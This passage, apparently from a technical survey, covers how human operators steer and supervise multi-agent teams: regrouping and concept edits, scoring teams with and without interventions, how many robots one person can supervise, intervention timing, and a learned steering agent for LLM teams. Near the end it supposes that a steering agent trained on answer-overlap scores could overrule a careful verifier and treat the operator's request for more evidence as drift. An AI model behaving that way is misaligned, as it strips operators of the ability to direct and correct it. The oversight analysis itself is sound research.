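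Regrouping by itself may also have had little effect. The software uses the groups to calculate group and team values, but in the method as published, each agent chooses its actions from its own values, which it calculates before the person suggests anything. CMQ has the same obstacle. The groups may have helped mainly by making it easier for the person to plan their own orders.

Real people seem to have taken part, since the researchers built the interface for them, but the paper doesn't report how many took part or whether they had played StarCraft before. It describes the method as suitable for non-experts, but an experienced player with no knowledge of machine learning would still be an expert at winning these battles.

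### Choosing between the two

| | Editing a concept | Regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator can express | A fact, or a choice if the designer included one | Which agents should work together |
| What the operator needs to know | The true value, and which related concepts are also wrong | Which division of labour suits the situation |
| What checks the correction first | Nothing | A critic trained on the task reward |
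| How a mistake shows | Odd behaviour, possibly in another agent, or no change at all | A low score from the critic, or a poor result later |

Regrouping requires knowledge that an operator is more likely to have. A fire chief may not know an aircraft's exact distance from a fire, but will usually have an opinion on which two aircraft should work together. The instruction is also much less precise, because putting two aircraft in the same group doesn't specify which fire they should fight or which should go first.

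The critic can catch a careless grouping, although it may also reject a good one if the task reward is wrong. Edited concepts have no such check, and the agent acts on whatever value it receives, so a mistyped distance can send it into a hillside. An interface could catch some of these errors by comparing the new value with the agent's estimate and prompting the operator to confirm a large difference. But nearly every useful correction to the tag robots would have triggered that prompt.

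## Checking that the steering worked and that one person can do it

When a steered team behaves well with the operator present, it may have learned the new goal, or the operator's interventions may still be producing the good behaviour. The wildfire scores, for example, came from flights in which a controller did much of the flying. To find out whether the team has learned the goal, the operator has to score it both with and without interventions.

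### Scoring the team twice

A basic test has four steps:

1. Copy the team before steering it, and train the copy for the same number of further steps without interventions. This is the unsteered team.
2. Freeze the networks of both teams and run them from the same starting conditions, with the operator free to intervene in the steered team.
3. Run the steered team again without any interventions.
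4. Score every episode on the old reward and on the operator's objective.

A reward that helped steer the team shouldn't also be used to score how well the team meets the operator's objective. It would be better to have a person rank the recordings without knowing which team made them.

Suppose the old reward counts trees saved, and the fire chief now cares most about the village. These invented results are averages over 100 episodes:

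| Team | Trees saved, operator active | Village saved, operator active | Trees saved, operator withdrawn | Village saved, operator withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | 40 | 20% |
| Team A | 34 | 90% | 35 | 85% |
| Team B | 34 | 90% | 40 | 22% |
| Team C | 34 | 90% | 18 | 30% |

With the operator active, the three steered teams look the same. Without the operator, Team A still protects the village, while Team B goes back to chasing trees because it was relying on the operator. Team C has lost much of its old skill and gained little of the new one. This could happen if the operator took over in every difficult situation, so the team never practised handling one.

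The gap of 2 percentage points between Team B and the unsteered team could easily be due to chance, but Team A's lead of 65 points is too large for that. Running many episodes still tests only one trained team, so the whole test needs to be repeated with several training seeds.

The old reward measures what the team gave up in the change, which for Team A is five trees per episode. If both scores had gone up, the steering might only have helped the team learn its original task, as M3HF was designed to do.

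How the operator withdraws depends on the method. With overrides and concept edits, the operator just stops intervening. After a reward change, the operator should also resume training without further steering and see whether the new behaviour lasts, because a frozen team doesn't use its reward. For a temporary order, Team B's result would be a success, because the team should return to its usual task when the order ends.

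The scoring rule also has to stay the same for all the teams. Keddouri and colleagues gave ten instructions to a frozen team trained to cover landmarks. The team's policy had no input for instructions, so the team succeeded in 85 per cent of episodes whichever instruction it was given. Its return under the shaped reward still ranged from −31.20 to −30.43, because each instruction changed the scoring weights. An operator who saw only these returns might conclude that some instructions had worked better than others.

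### What to compare the operator with

Team A's result doesn't yet show that the operator's judgement was responsible. Suppose another team receives the same number of interventions, of the same length, but at random times and with random targets. If that team saves the village in 45 per cent of episodes after the interventions stop, then 25 of Team A's 65 points may have come from something simpler, such as visiting parts of the island that the aircraft usually ignored. The operator can separate the effects of timing and content by running two more versions, one with the operator's commands at random moments and one with random commands at the moments the operator chose.

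A harder test is to compare the operator with a scripted rule, such as one that sends the nearest aircraft to the village whenever the fire comes within a set distance. If a team steered by this rule reaches 83 per cent, the operator adds almost nothing in these conditions, and the rule doesn't take up anyone's time.

Fully retraining a team on the corrected reward shows how much improvement was possible. If the retrained team saves the village in 92 per cent of episodes, Team A has closed 65 of the 72 points between the unsteered and retrained teams, or 90 per cent of the gap. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation where they know the true objective. An operator who can't write a correct reward has to retrain on the best one available. The comparison should also include the operator's hours, because steering that takes two days of the operator's time may be a poor alternative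 to retraining overnight.

### What a simulated human leaves out

In most of the steering experiments, a program or a language model took the operator's place. These stand-ins usually respond on time and never get tired, so the results may overstate how well real people would do.

A real operator's commands can arrive late. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) found that communication delays made it harder for people to guide a swarm towards targets, and that a display predicting the swarm's movements helped to remove this effect.

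People can also make the same mistake repeatedly, such as always confusing the second aircraft with the third. A learning algorithm can average out random errors, but not a repeated error like this.

Inconsistency causes a different problem for methods that copy the operator. If the operator sometimes flies left around a hill and sometimes right, a policy that averages the two will fly into the hill. *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* (Mattson, 2026) describes a method that lets one person teach a team by demonstrating the task for one robot at a time. Mattson reports that it did more than three times as well as several other single-teacher methods, but acknowledges that it relies on consistent demonstrations. He plans further trials with human participants.

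An operator's workload also depends on recent changes in swarm size. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested this with 34 people who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate their own workload. Compared with viewers whose swarm had already been that size, people tended to report the same or higher workload after a small decrease in the number of drones, and the same or lower workload after a small increase. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew by that much at once.

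The participants only monitored the drones, and software could do most of that job. But the results suggest that an operator who has just taken on a second team may perform worse than one who has been supervising both for a while. A simulated operator whose performance doesn't depend on past workload would perform the same in both cases.

Researchers can give a simulated operator some of these weaknesses, such as delays, repeated mistakes or missed requests, and increase them until steering no longer helps. If that happens once commands arrive ten seconds late, the method is unlikely to suit a person who needs twenty seconds to understand the situation. Researchers still need to measure real people to choose realistic delays and error rates.

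### How many robots one person can supervise

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can usefully control. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017) describes an early study that estimated it as

$$\text{fan-out}\approx\frac{\text{time a robot can work alone}}{\text{time the person needs to instruct it}}$$

If an aircraft can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can manage about six aircraft. In one study, people assigned goals to simulated robots, and adding robots beyond about eight brought little further benefit.

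One person can direct many more agents by instructing them in groups. The best evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which tested swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles at military training sites built to look like towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on its final field exercise, in November 2021. On the main days of data collection, one commander at a time used a virtual-reality headset to control 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 virtual ones.

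Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. They conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots.

This conclusion depends on how much work the system and other people did for the commander:

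- The team prepared mission plans in advance. The commander started each phase and could add orders such as surveying a building, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby.
- Other people set out the vehicles, changed their batteries and watched for hazards. The experimenter passed on the radio messages that needed the commander's attention.
- The only two commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week.

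Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. A fire chief with a day's training and no prepared plays would probably manage far fewer aircraft.

The workload estimates also have a large gap in visual workload. The commander couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers used an average from an existing model. That average can't show when the commander had too much to look at, which may be the most likely kind of overload in this job.

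The commanders also rated their own fatigue from 1 to 100 about every ten minutes. The ratings averaged about 52 in two morning shifts of 3 and 3.5 hours, and between 18 and 51 in four shorter indoor shifts. The commanders and conditions varied between shifts, so shift length may not explain the difference.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET system, whose final exercise tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. Both systems were built for giving orders to working robots. An operator who has to find out why a learned team is pursuing the wrong goal needs to look much more closely, and a low workload doesn't show that a commander would notice the problem. Requests for help also add to the workload, and a team that requested help as often as HARP's did would leave the operator little time for a second team.

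### Waiting for the team to settle

Operators can also do harm by acting too soon. Walker and colleagues introduced the term *neglect benevolence* for cases where a swarm does better if the operator waits before giving the next command, since the robots may still be adjusting to the previous one.

Suppose several aircraft are gathering over a lake, and the farthest is 80 metres out of position. While they gather, this error halves at every step. Once the operator sends them to the village, 10 steps away, the error shrinks by only 10 per cent per step because they are also travelling. They can start work at the village when the error is 5 metres or less.

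| Steps the operator waits | Error when the aircraft leave | Step at which they can start work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 m | 27 |
| 1 | 40 m | 21 |
| 2 | 20 m | 16 |
| 3 | 10 m | 13 |
| 4 | 5 m | 14 |

If the operator sends them at once, they reach the village at step 10 but spend another 17 steps getting into position. Waiting three steps is best, and waiting longer wastes time.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that this effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating when best to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found, in a study with people, that operators could learn to approximate the best timing. Displays that clearly showed the swarm's progress towards agreement could improve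 their performance.

This doesn't mean slow communication helps. An operator who waits on purpose can still see what the swarm is doing now, but one who gets delayed information may be reacting to a situation that has passed.

The exact calculation requires a model of how the robots settle after commands given at different times, which an operator won't have for a team of neural networks. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests a rougher estimate based on the time since the last intervention, how closely the robots' directions match the intended one, and how well the robots stay together. If the team is simulated, the operator could also copy it, give each copy the same command after a different wait, and see which wait works best.

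### Helping the operator decide when to step in

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) argues that meaningful control of a swarm depends not just on having a person involved, but also on what the operator can see, how the system presents uncertainty, and whether the operator can contest and override what the swarm does. Two recent methods are meant to improve what the operator sees, one before the team starts work and the other afterwards.

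In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) studied summaries that prepare people to supervise a single agent. In their model, a person can take over for a fixed number of steps at a penalty $c$, so a takeover is worthwhile only if it improves the outcome by more than $c$. To judge this, the person must know where the agent performs badly.

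A summary consists of a few recorded episodes. To score one, the software trains a classifier $f$ on those episodes alone and tests how well it predicts the agent's actions in a separate set $\tilde D$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tilde D}\log P_f(a\mid s)$$

A higher score means the summary is more informative about the agent's general behaviour, at least for the classifier. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five episodes from 1,000, so the software uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines good summaries to look for better ones.

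The experiment used a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway but could only accelerate or only brake in the leftmost lane. Participants watched a five-episode summary, then looked at ten pairs of paused clips and chose the clip in each pair where they would take control. Five of the pairs had a right answer. Among 160 participants, those who saw a high-scoring summary chose better than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

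This is useful evidence from real people, but nobody took control of a moving car, and the study had no group without a summary. An earlier pilot also found that people gave too much weight to collisions. If a summary contained a collision, they tended to associate that summary with other scenes containing collisions, even when the cars' speeds and lane changes differed.

The score may also favour ordinary behaviour over rare failures. Adding one to the summary would barely raise the score, because the situation it shows is just as rare in the test episodes. An operator's summary should therefore include some failures chosen for their severity. For a team, it should also show how the agents respond to each other's mistakes.

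Keddouri and colleagues built a system that reports on episodes after they happen. It records the agents' actions, their value estimates and events in the task. A second component picks out key moments using the gaps between the values of an agent's possible actions, and a language model turns these moments into a written account. In each of three tasks, the system produced accounts of all 100 episodes, taking about three seconds per episode.

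The system produces text quickly and reliably, but those figures don't measure whether the accounts are accurate or whether people make better decisions after reading them. The researchers didn't test the accounts on operators. Each account comes with the recorded moments it is based on, so somebody could check it. But in the StarCraft task, an average battle of only 19 steps had 12 key moments, so looking only at those moments hardly reduces what the operator has to review.

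The value estimates cause a further problem if the reward is wrong. If the reward gives a village no value, an aircraft's estimates may be almost the same for guarding the village and abandoning it, and the report could then leave out the decision the fire chief most needs to know about. An operator who relies on these reports therefore also needs reports based on their own list of important events.

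### Software that decides when to steer

If one person can't watch everything, another model might be able to help. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a steering agent that supervises language models as they search for answers to questions. The steering agent tries to correct goal drift, where an agent concentrates on a temporary subtask at the expense of the overall goal.

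The team has a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. Whenever one of them is about to pass on its work, the steering agent makes up to two decisions:

1. A fast check estimates how much an intervention here could change the final result. It takes about 0.3 seconds.
2. If the estimate is high enough, the model reasons for about 30 seconds. It then either attaches advice to the work or sends it back for revision.

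The team waits during this time. That is acceptable for a search task, but a wildfire would keep burning.

The operator can set a threshold $\tau$ to control how often the second step happens. If the fast check gives an estimate $v$, the probability $p$ of starting the second step follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{v/(1-v)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}$$

With a threshold of 0.8, an estimate of 0.5 leads to an intervention 20 per cent of the time, and an estimate of 0.9 leads to one about 69 per cent of the time. The budget is therefore an average rate, and the steering agent can exceed it on a particular question.

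To train the steering agent, the researchers returned to intermediate points in earlier runs and tried four interventions at each. They let the team finish the task twice after each intervention and compared the average reward $\bar R_j$ with the average $b$ when nobody intervened. The fast check learned to rank the points by

$$q=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left|\bar R_j-b\right|$$

This formula doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the team averages 0.6 alone and all four interventions lower that to 0.2, the point gets a priority of 0.4. If they all raise it to 0.8, the priority is only 0.2. The fast check can therefore pick moments when doing nothing would be best. The second step, which is rewarded in training for interventions that improve the result, then has to find one that doesn't make things worse.

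The researchers scored the answers by F1, a measure of how many words they share with a known correct answer. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over seven sets of questions:

| Steering | F1 | Interventions per question | Agent turns per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, on 25% of turns | 41.4 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Trained, on 25% of turns | 46.4 | 2.7 | 10.4 |
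| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.3 | 10.2 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at every handoff | 47.8 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

The steering agent did harm when it was untrained, and more interventions did more harm. After training, it helped most on questions that require several pieces of evidence. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, the team that was steered on 25 per cent of turns scored 2 to 4 points lower than the unsteered team.

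At the lower rate, each trained intervention added about 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 when the agent intervened at every handoff. This fits the claim that the fast check finds the more useful moments, but the first few interventions might help most regardless of when they happen. Testing the same number of interventions at random moments would settle the question, but Shen and colleagues didn't do this.

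Only the steering agent learned while the five team members stayed fixed, so this isn't cooperative MARL. In the four-step test, the team would look like Team B because it would go back to its old behaviour as soon as somebody switched off the steering agent.

The steering agent learned its goal from the answer key, and no person checked what it had learned. That works for trivia questions, but an operator whose goal has changed rarely has an answer key. Shen and colleagues describe a verifier that keeps rejecting correct answers as an example of goal drift. For medical questions, an operator might want that caution, but F1 does not measure the quality of the evidence. A steering agent trained on F1 could learn to overrule the careful verifier, and might treat the operator's request for more evidence as drift.

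The operator should therefore test the steering agent the same way as the team, by judging answers from the steered and unsteered teams without knowing which is which. Reading a sample of the handoffs the agent let through would also help, since the record of its interventions won't include the mistakes it ignored. If the agent regularly accepts poorly supported answers, a larger budget won't help until somebody corrects the reward it learned from.
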